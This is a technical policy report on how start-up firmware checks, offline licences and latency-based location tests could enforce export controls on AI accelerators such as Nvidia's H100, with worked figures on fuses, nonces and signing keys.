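# Firmware authorisation checks in AI chips: how a start-up test could disable or slow an accelerator

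## How an accelerator starts up and where a check can sit

A firmware authorisation check is a test that a chip runs on itself at start-up, before it accepts any work, to determine what it may do. Proposals for such checks concern accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI training and use, such as Nvidia's H100. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors, and the literature often calls them GPUs. Firmware is the low-level program, stored with the chip, that starts and manages it. Under the proposals, this program would check for a licence, meaning a signed message that allows one named chip a stated amount of use, or for evidence that the chip is in a permitted country. If it found neither, it could keep the chip from starting, switch off some of its features or cap its speed. Supporters mostly want to use these checks to enforce the export controls through which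 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

*Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, includes a smuggling case. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The original sale looked lawful and the chips are genuine. When someone in China powers on one of these chips, no official or Nvidia employee is present, and the firmware is the only thing there that the manufacturer still controls. As far as public documents show, today's firmware would start the chip in China exactly as it did in Malaysia.

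Diversion is the trade's word for moving a lawfully sold chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive telling senators on 3 December 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers that contain Nvidia chips.

A start-up test of this kind, called a boot check in the rest of this report, has very little reliable information to use. An accelerator has no satellite receiver, and it ordinarily gets the date and its network connection from the server around it, whose owner may want to cheat. The check therefore has to rely on cryptographic evidence that the owner cannot forge.

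### Signatures, keys and fuses

A digital signature is a number, attached to a file, that only the holder of a secret key could have computed and that anyone can verify. Nvidia's chips use a method called RSA. A hash function reduces the file to a short fingerprint, h, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. The manufacturer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It computes the signature s = hᵈ mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after division by n. Anyone with the file can recompute h and check whether sᵉ mod n equals it.

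In a small example, n is 33, e is 3, the secret signing key d is 7, and the fingerprint is 4. The signer computes 4⁷, which is 16,384. Dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the signature. The verifier cubes 16 to get 4,096, and dividing by 33 leaves 4, which matches the fingerprint. Finding d is easy when n is 33, but nobody knows a practical way to do it on existing computers when n is 3,072 bits long, the size Nvidia uses. Real systems also pad the fingerprint before signing it.

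Secure boot applies this test at start-up, so each program runs only if its maker's signature is valid. No earlier program can verify the first one, so the manufacturer fixes it in read-only memory when it makes the chip. This first program is called the boot ROM, and not even the manufacturer can change it afterwards.

Chips also contain fuses, memory bits that a manufacturer or a program can set once and never clear. Fuses suit information that should hold for the life of the chip, such as an identity number or the oldest firmware version the chip may load. The chip needs a minimum version because firmware signatures do not expire. A three-year-old release with a known security flaw still has a valid signature, and an owner who disliked a new check could load firmware from before the check existed. Rollback protection prevents this by recording the minimum version in a form that can only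 increase.

A signing key lets a chip identify its maker. Each chip also holds a device key, a secret key unique to it, which lets someone far away identify the chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) outlines the process: the chip collects information about itself and signs it with the device key, and the manufacturer keeps a record of every chip's matching public key. The signed report is called an attestation. Whoever requests one can include a nonce, a fresh random number, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report. An attestation can show which chip replied and what firmware it was running, but the signature alone does not show where the chip is.

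### From power-on to the first job

Much of Nvidia's firmware is closed, but the developers of Nova, an open driver for Nvidia chips in the Linux operating system, have documented how the chips start. A driver is the software through which a server's main processor, the host, operates a device. The Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* describes Nova as the intended successor to nouveau, an older open driver. The start-up sequence described here comes from the same documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* and applies to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and to Blackwell, which followed it.

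1. Power reaches the chip. A small dedicated processor inside it, the Foundation Security Processor or FSP, starts at once from its boot ROM, without waiting for the host.
2. The FSP completes its own secure boot.
3. On the host, Linux loads the Nova driver. The driver reads a status register on the chip over and over until it shows that the FSP is ready.
4. The driver sends the FSP a single message. It contains the address, in the server's memory, of the next piece of firmware, together with a 384-bit fingerprint, a public key, a signature and the location of some start-up settings.
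5. The FSP verifies the signature. If it is good, the FSP starts that piece of firmware; if not, the driver gets an error back.
6. The new firmware in turn authenticates and launches the main management firmware, which Nvidia calls GSP-RM.
7. The driver can now offer the chip to ordinary software, and the first job arrives.

The signature test in step 4 protects the chip only if the chip also confirms that the public key is genuine. Otherwise, if the public key comes in the same message as the signature, an attacker could make a signature with his own key and send the matching public key with it. Chip designers usually make this check possible by storing a fingerprint of the genuine key in ROM or fuses.

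The owner's server stores the firmware files and sends them to the chip at each start, so the owner can withhold or damage them. But as long as secure boot works, the owner cannot alter the files and still have a working chip.

Ampere, the generation before Hopper, took more stages to reach the same point. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, a boot ROM in one small controller verifies a loader program, which verifies the management firmware and starts it on another controller. The Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)* describes a program in the card's ROM that runs after every reset, before the host driver loads, to verify firmware and start several other controllers. Code on these chips also runs at different privilege levels. The hardware verifies the most trusted code, which can reach nearly everything on the chip. The management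 firmware runs one level down and is authorised by the code above it. A check inside the management firmware would therefore be only as secure as the stages that verify that firmware.

On Hopper, software can also use the FSP to read and change stored configuration values, which the developers call knobs. Each knob has an active value, which applies to the current session, and a persistent value, which takes effect at the next start. Knobs control features such as memory error correction, NVLink (the fast connection between accelerators) and confidential computing, a mode that shields a customer's data from the operator of the server. The documentation does not connect any of them with a licence. Still, a chip that reads a stored value at start-up and then behaves differently already has some of the machinery that a boot check would need to limit a chip without disabling it.

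### Where a check could go

The boot ROM is the earliest place a check can sit. Its code runs at every start-up, and the chip's owner cannot replace it. But a check there would work only on chips made after the designers added it, and any mistake would last as long as the chip. The check could read the fuses to test permanent facts about the chip, such as whether the factory had marked it as an export model, but it would have no trustworthy date and no outside connection. The boot ROM is therefore useful for protecting a check that runs later, but it is a poor place for rules that a government may soon want to revise.

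The security processor, which comes next, looks more promising. On Hopper it already receives signed material from the host and returns either success or an error. A licence could be sent the same way, and the FSP could hold back the management firmware until the licence passed. This is an inference from the documented sequence, and Nvidia has announced no such plan. Code at this point could check that the right authority signed the licence and that the licence names this chip. With access to protected memory, it could also check that the licence had not been used before. It could not establish who was operating the machine or whether the authority would still grant the same licence today. Nor could it establish the chip's location from the host's report alone, since an owner in China can make a server report that it is in Johor.

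A check that runs only at start-up can also go a long time without being repeated, because servers can stay on for long periods. A chip that passes in January and never loses power is not checked again. This is the main argument for putting at least part of the check in the management firmware, which keeps running while the chip works. This firmware can count clock cycles and compare the count with the licence. It can also use the host's network connection to exchange messages with distant servers as part of a location test. In Petrie's design, which is not tied to a particular chip, the licence check begins after secure boot and repeats whenever the allowance runs out. On a Hopper chip, GSP-RM would be the natural place for this check, though this too is an inference.

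Management firmware has no information about what a computation is for, because the requests it handles don't include that. Petrie's design avoids the issue by measuring clock cycles, partly because he aims to enable or disable a chip, not to regulate what it works on.

The host driver comes last. It can look up the date, the server's network address and the name of the logged-in user, and it can contact a licensing office over the internet. But it can't be trusted to enforce a licence, because it runs on the owner's machine and, in the sequence above, the chip verifies its firmware but never the driver. Nova's source code is public, so an owner who found a licence check in it could delete the lines and build a new copy. The driver can still carry licences in and attestations out, but the decision has to be made on the accelerator.

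### Kill switches, trackers and fixed limits

Public debate about these checks tends to confuse several different devices, especially the boot check and the kill switch. heise online's *Nvidia's response to China* defines kill switches as the ability to switch off hardware remotely and so make it unusable. China's internet regulator had accused Nvidia of building such switches into its accelerators. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in an August 2025 blog post that anything of the kind would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" (quoted in GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*, 2025).

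In a boot check, the chip itself tests a condition as it starts up, unlike a kill switch, which stops a working chip when somebody elsewhere sends a command. The owner can know about the condition in advance. If the licence is valid for another month, the owner can keep using the chip for that month. A design that works offline also has no standing channel for an "off" command that an intruder could capture.

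How reassuring this is depends on why one objects to kill switches. Petrie counts it as an advantage that regulators could stop the use of a chip by not issuing new licences. If they did this to a country that had fallen out with Washington, a hospital there would still lose the use of its chips, only more slowly than with a kill switch. NVIDIA's post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* objects to built-in controls that can disable GPUs remotely "without user knowledge and consent". An openly announced licence requirement would meet the objection about knowledge, but the objection about consent would be harder to meet, at least where a government had made the requirement a condition of sale.

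Location reporting is different because a report alone does not stop anything. Nvidia's location-reporting software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional for customers at first, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. The Chip Security Act, a bill now before Congress, would similarly require chipmakers to track their advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

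The bill need not involve the chip, since it would accept building inspections or company statements as well as location signals from the processor, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that officials would learn where a diverted processor was but could not deactivate it.

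Location verification and licensing can be combined. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats them as separate mechanisms, but also raises the possibility of using reliable location evidence to deactivate chips in export-controlled countries. A boot check on location would decide inside the chip whether to deactivate it, using the same measurement that a location verification system would report.

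A limit in the host driver can look like a boot check, since in both cases the customer sees a chip that runs slowly or not at all. If replacing the driver removes the limit, the limit was in the driver, not the chip.

Manufacturers can also fix limits before sale. The H20, which heise online describes as a modified version of the H100 for China, has reduced performance wherever it is used. Its limit does not depend on a start-up test or need renewal, but a customer who later obtained permission for a faster chip would have to buy one. A boot check is conditional, so the same hardware could run at full speed for a licensed owner and stay idle for a thief. That flexibility is most of its appeal to policymakers, but it also gives attackers a way to get full speed by faking the condition.

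### From the CNAS and RAND reports to Petrie's design

The idea of a licence for AI chips entered the policy literature mainly through two 2024 reports. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it confirmed that the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, an up-to-date operating licence. CNAS estimated that leading firms could build the necessary hardware security in 18 months to four years. As a stopgap, it suggested that firmware updates could put an early version of the licence on exported chips, as an extra precaution for shipments to places with a high risk of diversion.

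The other report was RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. Rohlf (2024), in an essay on both reports, found that they propose similar schemes, in which the GPU verifies a signed licence before it performs the authorised work. He also pointed out that this is very close in concept to digital rights management, the technology that film and software companies use to prevent copying. Rohlf worried that a state trying to get round export controls would spend far more on the attempt than anyone has spent on unlocking a phone, and that a single flaw common to every chip would allow all of them to be unlocked at little cost.

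Petrie worked out the stopgap in detail. He credits the mechanism, which he calls Offline Licensing, to earlier work from CNAS and RAND, and he aimed for the simplest possible version, one that could be added to chips already sold. He estimated that existing chips could support it within a year if they had firmware verification, rollback protection and secure memory that survives a loss of power, and he read Nvidia's public documentation as implying that the H100 has all three. He guessed that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. These are rough figures from outside Nvidia, and Petrie says the details needed to settle them are not public. The firmware version was meant to serve until manufacturers had prepared a more secure hardware version, two to four years off, that would accept the same licences.

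Later work has classified and compared such ideas more than it has built them. Ansari (2026) classifies 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and says that the ones cited in policy proposals remain largely unexamined from an engineering perspective.

No accelerator is publicly known to ship with a boot check on licence or location. CNAS wrote in December 2024 that no widely deployed technical solution could prevent an unauthorised person from using an AI chip after export. In August 2025, Nvidia said, "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." That statement cannot settle the matter alone, because it is the company's own account of its closed firmware and strictly concerns kill switches. Legislators' plans also suggest that no such check is in use. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman and physicist who once designed chips, told Reuters he planned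 to require rules that would keep unlicensed chips from booting. In November 2026, Infobae reported that he still planned to include a licence requirement in a bill the following year.

The closest products already on sale control only certain features or uses of a chip. CNAS notes that some chip firms offer operating licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely, and Rohlf mentions Intel products with hardware functions that the company could switch on or off in the same way. Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its chips in 2021. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler to write than the mining restrictions, because it would not have to distinguish between kinds of work.

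## Checking a licence

Under offline licensing, a chip works only with a valid licence. The method is called offline because the chip can check the licence without a live connection. CNAS compares this to the product licences that unlock proprietary software. Chip companies already sell licences for single features, such as the Intel On Demand scheme that O'Gara and colleagues cite, but an offline licence would cover the whole chip and would expire. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) gives the fullest public design.

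### The licence and its four tests

A licence in Petrie's design is a small file with three fields. The device ID identifies the chip, the licence ID is a serial number, and the third field is the number of clock cycles the chip may run, which is 10¹⁵ in Petrie's sample licence. A clock cycle is one tick of the signal that paces the chip's circuits. The regulator uses its secret key to sign the three fields together, so the owner cannot alter any of them.

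The chip accepts a licence only if all of these hold:

- The device ID matches the chip's own.
- The licence ID is larger than that of any licence the chip has already used.
- The allowance is a reasonable number, which rules out a negative one, for example.
- The signature fits the contents and matches the regulator's public key.

The test on the allowance guards against mistakes, even though the regulator has signed the number. Software can misread a negative number as a very large positive one. In a common 64-bit format, −1 becomes about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, enough cycles to run a chip at 1.7 GHz for more than 340 years.

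O'Gara and colleagues describe a chip that rejects any licence ID lower than the last one it used. Taken literally, that rule would let an owner keep reloading the latest licence. Petrie requires an ID higher than the last one used, which prevents this reuse.

The firmware contains the regulator's public key. The manufacturer signs the firmware, so an owner cannot replace the key with his own. Whoever signs the firmware therefore chooses whose licences the chip will accept. Petrie does not say which body should decide on licences, except that it should probably not be the manufacturer, which might want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. He would let manufacturers deliver the licences from their existing servers. This is safe because a manufacturer could delay or lose a signed licence but could not alter it.

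### From start-up to the halt at zero

After secure boot, the firmware does the following:

```
allowance = 0
repeat:
    find the lowest-numbered stored licence where
        device_id  = this chip's ID
        licence_id > last_used_id
        cycles     is a reasonable number
        signature  matches the regulator's public key

    if there is none:
        report "no licence" and refuse all computation
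        wait until someone supplies one, then search again

    last_used_id = licence_id          (permanent record)
    allowance    = allowance + cycles

    while allowance > 0:
        run jobs, subtracting each clock cycle
    halt
```

The chip records the licence before it does any work. If it did so later, an owner could run some jobs, cut the power before the record was made, and reuse the licence. The drawback of Petrie's sequence is that an honest owner loses one licence if the power fails at the wrong moment.

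Petrie wants the chip to store several licences at once, so that it can move to the next without interrupting a job. The search for the lowest-numbered licence is an addition to his outline, but the ID test makes it necessary, because a chip that used licence 9 before 7 and 8 would then reject both.

The chip has to compare the meter with the allowance often, and at a point the owner can't bypass. If the comparison ran only when a certain type of job began, the owner could run one long job of another type and never trigger it. Petrie proposes tying the comparison to operations that happen constantly and are difficult to disable.

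In this design, a chip without a licence refuses all computation, though O'Gara and colleagues also allow for one that keeps running at reduced capacity. Either way, the regulator does not have to reach the chip to stop or slow it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, calls this a deadman's switch, after the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. He argues that nothing else would be reliable, because an "off" signal may not reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet.

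### What the meter counts

At an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), the sample licence of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts about 588,000 seconds, or 6.8 days. If the owner slowed the chip to 1 GHz, the licence would last 11.6 days, but the chip would do less work each day.

Petrie chose clock cycles mainly because they are simple. They are the closest stand-in for the time a chip has been in use, which makes it easy to write a rule around them, and every AI chip can count them. A chip probably has several clocks, so the firmware could compare their readings to detect tampering with one of them. To deter tampering, a mismatch has to carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current licence, but an honest owner with a faulty clock would face the same penalty.

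O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on RAND's 2024 report, list other things a meter could count. Each suits a different kind of rule.

| Unit | What it tracks | Difficulty for a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | How long the chip runs, adjusted for speed | Counts light and heavy work alike |
| Arithmetic operations | Matrix multiplication, the bulk of AI work | Floating-point and integer units need separate counts |
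| Memory transfers | Movement of model weights and training data | Software can rearrange the same job to need fewer |
| Transfers between chips | Work spread over many accelerators | Misses jobs that fit on one chip |
| Energy | How hard the chip works | Efficient settings stretch the allowance |
| Calendar time | Days since issue | Needs a trustworthy clock that runs while the chip is off |

Operations are the unit with the most support after clock cycles, because AI laws already use them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body give each chip a quota of operations, so that a training run above a certain size would need renewed approval. A quota on each chip does not ensure this by itself, because a developer can divide a run among many chips. If every chip may perform 10²¹ operations, a developer with 10,000 chips can reach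 10²⁵ before any chip has to renew. Above that level, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The regulator would therefore have to consider all of an owner's chips when setting the quota. Cycle-based licences have the same limitation, but it matters less in Petrie's proposal, which uses them to decide who may run a chip at all.

Much of the counting hardware already exists. Ansari reports, citing RAND, that the H100 has performance counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, and that designers could add logic to cap these at a maximum set by a licence. But Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues note that users can control and reset performance counters. Users must not be able to control a licence meter, and it may reset only when a new licence arrives.

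Ansari puts on-chip metering in the category "requires R&D", his label for mechanisms that are plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie is more optimistic and guesses that a proof of concept would take three months. They differ partly because Ansari's category mostly concerns secure counts of operations, including designs that need new circuits, while Petrie needs only a cycle count that firmware can read. Ansari also takes the more cautious figure wherever his sources disagree. Neither tested a meter on a real accelerator, and Petrie's estimate assumes that Nvidia's firmware can keep its count away from the owner.

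### How many licences a chip can record

The chip needs a record of used licences that survives a loss of power and the owner cannot erase. Petrie suggests using spare fuses for this record. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of them, but says the public documents on the H100 do not make clear how much room it has.

O'Gara and colleagues describe burning the fuses in sequence, one for each licence. A burned fuse can't be restored, so each new record requires burning at least one more, and no other encoding could record more licences with the same fuses. An ordinary binary counter, for example, would have to clear two bits to go from 3 (011) to 4 (100).

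If a chip has 64 spare fuses and a working life of five years, or 1,826 days, each licence must last 1,826 ÷ 64, or about 28.5 days. At 1.7 GHz, that is 4.2 × 10¹⁵ cycles, roughly four times Petrie's sample.

This calculation assumes that the chip never loses power. In Petrie's design the remaining allowance disappears when the owner switches the chip off, and the next start requires a new licence. A chip that runs for *s* days between restarts, on licences of *L* days, burns *s* ÷ *L* fuses each time, rounded up. The 64 fuses would last as follows:

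| Owner switches the chip off | With 6.8-day licences | With 28.5-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 62 weeks | 5 years |
| Every four weeks | 52 weeks | 4.9 years |
| Every week | 32 weeks | 64 weeks |
| Every day | 64 days | 64 days |

A chip that restarts weekly wastes three-quarters of each 28.5-day licence and runs out of fuses after 64 weeks, less than a quarter of its intended life. With Petrie's sample licence, which expires about five hours before the week ends, the chip uses two licences a week instead of one and loses nearly all of the second when it restarts.

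Larger licences don't solve this, because even a year-long licence would burn one fuse at each start. They also weaken the regulator's control. If smugglers take a chip the day after it opens a 28.5-day licence, they can keep it running for four more weeks, as long as they keep the power on.

Protected memory that the chip can rewrite would help. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could save a running count once an hour and round it up at each start. A weekly restart would then waste about an hour of allowance instead of three weeks. A manufacturer could also put more one-way memory in future chips. In a 2025 paper, Petrie estimates that daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 bits. Neither remedy helps chips already sold without the memory, which are the chips a firmware update is meant to reach.

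### A fresh request at every start

Petrie has an alternative for chips with no suitable memory, in which the chip asks for permission each time it starts. His 2025 paper gives the steps in more detail, for a version that repeats the check in thousands of small circuits across the chip:

1. The allowance is zero at power-on.
2. The chip generates a nonce and sends it out, probably through the owner's systems.
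3. The regulator decides whether to approve the request. If it does, it signs a licence that contains this nonce.
4. The chip verifies the signature, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and adds the allowance.
5. The countdown runs as before. At zero the chip stops until a licence for a new nonce arrives.

The chip does not need a permanent list of used licences, because it accepts only a licence issued for its current nonce, a number meant to be used once. This depends on nonces never repeating. Petrie proposes 128-bit nonces, which have about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. For a million chips with a thousand circuits each, renewing twice a day for five years, he puts the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier licence at 10⁻²⁵. His inputs give 10⁻²⁶, but either figure is negligible.

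The request also has to identify the chip that sent it. Otherwise, a company with 1,000 approved accelerators could forward the nonces of 100 smuggled ones and explain the extra requests as restarts. The chip could identify itself by signing each request with its device key. Stored licences don't need this step because the regulator writes the device ID into the licence.

Stored licences are much easier to use than nonce-based ones in data centres that keep their machines off the internet. The owner collects the device IDs, sends them to the regulator by email or through a website, and loads the resulting files from a storage device. One delivery can cover months. With nonces, nobody can prepare the responses in advance because the nonces do not exist until the chips have started, so someone has to carry data out of the building and back in at every restart.

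Commercial software vendors have faced a milder form of the problem. For customers with isolated networks, the equipment maker Cisco offers licences that staff check out by copying and pasting text between the product and a website. In its white paper, Cisco recommends a local licence server instead for more than about 30 devices. A local server could hand out stored accelerator licences without holding any secret, but to answer nonces it would need a signing key, which the regulator would be leaving in the building of the company it is trying to control.

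Stored licences also make outages easier to handle, because a chip with a few in reserve can restart without the network. For nonce requests, Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. The longer licences help a chip that stays on while the connection is down, but they don't help after a power cut, because the chip's allowance returns to zero. If a storm cuts off both the electricity and the network, chips that rely on nonce requests stay idle after the power returns until somebody restores contact with the regulator.

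Stored licences and nonces can require the same number of signatures. A million chips that restart every week need 52 million licences a year, or fewer than two a second on average, which is little work for a computer. The regulator can sign stored licences in batches on a machine that is never connected to the internet. With nonces, it has to run a service day and night and give that service access to its signing key. The service also has to handle surges, such as when 100,000 accelerators at one site all request licences at once after a power cut. However, nonces let the regulator refuse a chip the next time it starts, while an owner with stored licences can go on using them.

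Petrie treats the nonce request as a substitute for secure memory, which seems right for chips already in use. If the H100 turns out to have only a few dozen spare fuses, stored licences would suit chips that seldom lose power, and the rest would need to use nonce requests.

### Copies, stockpiles and stolen keys

An owner with one valid licence might try to load it on many chips. Each chip keeps its own record of used licences, so each would treat the copy as new. In the smuggling case described earlier, one licence could have started all 2,400 chips. The device ID prevents this as long as each chip has a different one and owners cannot rewrite it. The ID does not have to be secret, and the owner must be able to read it to apply for a licence. Petrie suggests that a chip without an ID could generate a random one and keep it in protected memory.

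Stockpiling is harder to prevent, because the licences involved are genuine. An owner who expects a cut-off can keep requesting licences and leave some unused. A licence measured in clock cycles has no expiry date, so it would still work years later. Petrie proposes that the regulator issue more licences only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones. If the regulator never allowed more than two unused licences of 28.5 days, a chip could run for at most about 12 weeks after a cut-off, counting the licence already in use. A smaller reserve would shorten this period but leave honest owners more exposed to outages.

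O'Gara and colleagues propose a real-time clock, which tracks the actual date, so that a licence could set a deadline for activation. This would deal with hoarding more directly, but the clock would need power while the chip was off or in transit, and protection against an owner who tried to slow it down.

The worst failure would be if someone stole the regulator's signing key, because they could then sign valid licences for any chip that checks licences against the matching public key. In a firmware design, the manufacturer could release an update containing a new public key, but an owner using forged licences would have a strong reason not to install it.

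Petrie would reduce the risk of forgery by requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence. Suppose thieves have a 5% chance each year of stealing any one regulator's key. If only one regulator holds a key, the yearly chance of forgery is 5%. With three regulators, it falls to about 0.7% if a licence needs two signatures, and to about 0.01% if it needs all three. These figures assume the thefts are independent, which is optimistic, since regulators might well buy the same equipment with the same flaws.

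Requiring more signatures also makes a licence easier to block. If each regulator has a 5% chance of being unreachable on a given day, the two-of-three rule blocks new licences on about 0.7% of days and the unanimous rule on about 14%. The choice is also political, because any one government could stop the chips by declining to sign under a unanimous rule, but would need a second government to decline as well under two-of-three. O'Gara and colleagues think research on licences from several parties could make multilateral control possible, though they regard who should issue them as mainly a policy question.

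Petrie's 2025 paper adds some ordinary precautions. Regulators could keep their keys in hardened signing devices and use different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not affect every chip. They would also need backups in several places. If every copy of a key were lost, no one could renew the licences signed with it, and the chips that relied on that key would stop working permanently unless the manufacturer could give them a new public key.

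### What a licence proves about the user

A valid licence proves that the holder of the regulator's key approved a stated amount of use on a particular chip. With a nonce, it also proves that the approval came after the chip started. It does not show who is operating the chip, where the chip is or what it is computing.

A regulator could ask about all of this before signing a licence. Petrie mentions application forms that cover the owner, the purpose and the location, but the chip cannot check the answers. In the smuggling case, the shell company in Malaysia looked like a lawful customer and would presumably have received its first licences. After moving the chips to China, it could have applied for more from its Malaysian address, since a device ID does not show where the chip is. Licensing would have forced the smugglers to keep lying for as long as they used the chips, but it would have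 stopped them only once the regulator learned of the move, perhaps from an inspector who returned and found empty racks.

Licence checks also leave a gap when customers use chips remotely. According to The Standard, some Chinese firms rent computing power from overseas data centres with Nvidia chips instead of buying the chips. An accelerator in such a data centre can have an honest owner, a permitted location and a valid licence while a company in Beijing trains a model on it. The regulator could make renewal depend on the data centre's checks on its customers, but the licence on the chip would look the same whether or not the data centre had done them. Ansari regards identity checks as technically straightforward for a single cloud provider, but warns that a customer refused by one provider can divide the work among several others.

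Some policy proposals rely on more control over licences than this design provides. Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that the United States allow larger exports of chips with approved security features, and lists offline licensing as a way to enforce limits on end users and locations. His draft rule mentions throttling a chip by "revoking an operating license", especially if someone moves it to a forbidden destination. Under Petrie's design, the regulator cannot revoke a licence that the chip already holds. It can only withhold the next one, so the delay before a restriction takes effect depends on how much allowance the regulator has already issued.

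*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant that would give the regulator some information about use. Accelerators would periodically send signed certificates about their work and lose some functions if confirmation of receipt did not arrive in time. An owner who stopped reporting would therefore lose performance. The certificates would be only as reliable as the software that produced them. That software would have to recognise a training run, which Petrie's cycle counter does not need to do.

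## Checking location

A licence does not show where a chip is, so the smugglers in the Malaysian case could have kept renewing theirs after the move to China. A location check would confirm roughly where the chip is before allowing it to work. The firmware cannot determine its location alone, so the proposals rely on computers elsewhere to measure how quickly the chip replies to them.

### Satellites and internet addresses

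Accelerators lack satellite receivers, though a designer could add one. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists satellite positioning built into the chip among the main ways to track one. But satellite signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. An antenna on the roof would get around the walls but would not prevent faking, because the owner controls the cable between the roof and the rack and can feed the chip a simulated signal that places it in, for example, Singapore.

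An internet address is also weak evidence of a chip's location. It identifies a point on a network, and the country listed for it in commercial databases is a guess. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which need a US licence for export to China, at addresses listed as Chinese in such databases. Lava warned that such evidence "is not definitive", as The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports, because the owner could be routing traffic through China from hardware somewhere else. A smuggler would do the reverse, for example by routing a Shenzhen chip's traffic through a rented server in Singapore so that everyone it contacts sees a Singaporean address.

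### Timing a signed reply

A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known place. It sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer. The chip signs the nonce with its device key and sends the result back, and the landmark stops the timer when the reply arrives. The signature shows which chip replied, and the elapsed time limits how far away that chip can be:

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, v is the fastest speed at which the signal could have travelled, and t is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km a second in ordinary optical fibre.

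Suppose a chip's export terms require it to stay in Singapore, where there is a landmark. Guangzhou is about 2,600 km away, so a signal's round trip is 5,200 km. This takes at least 26 milliseconds (ms) over fibre, or about 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the chip replies in 4 ms, it is within 600 km of the landmark, whatever equipment its owner has bought, so it cannot be in Guangzhou.

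The landmark should use the 17 ms cut-off, which depends only on the speed of light in a vacuum. The 26 ms cut-off assumes that the owner uses ordinary fibre, but microwave and satellite links carry signals at close to the vacuum speed. Sanya, on the south coast of Hainan island, is closer to Singapore than Guangzhou is, at about 2,000 km, which lowers the cut-off to about 13 ms.

| Fastest reply to Singapore | Greatest distance over fibre | Greatest distance at vacuum speed | Could the chip be in Sanya? | Could it be in Guangzhou? |
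|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | No | No |
| 13 ms | 1,300 km | 1,950 km | No | No |
| 17 ms | 1,700 km | 2,550 km | Only with a link faster than fibre | No |
| 22 ms | 2,200 km | 3,300 km | Yes | Only with a link faster than fibre |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | Yes | Yes |

An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look nearer, because the reply depends on a nonce that nobody can know before the landmark sends it. A chip in Guangzhou can therefore appear to be in Moscow, but not in Singapore.

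A rule is safer if it requires owners to prove that a chip is close to a permitted place, because added delay only makes this harder to prove. If officials instead search for chips that appear to be in China, a smuggler can add delay until the chip appears to be elsewhere. CNAS (2025) recommends the safer approach, with features that let an owner prove that a chip is not in China.

Congestion and indirect routes also can only lengthen the reply time, so a landmark can repeat the test a hundred times and keep the fastest result. One fast reply is enough for the chip to pass. A slow reply shows very little, because a busy network could have caused the delay.

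Honest owners far from a landmark can fail the check because their chips' replies arrive too late. Bangkok is about 1,400 km from Singapore, so a signal needs at least 14 ms to make the round trip over perfectly straight fibre, which misses the 13 ms cut-off. Putting landmarks near the data centres would solve this. Transformer cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Renting space on existing cloud servers could cost less, but the regulator would then have to trust the cloud company about where those servers are.

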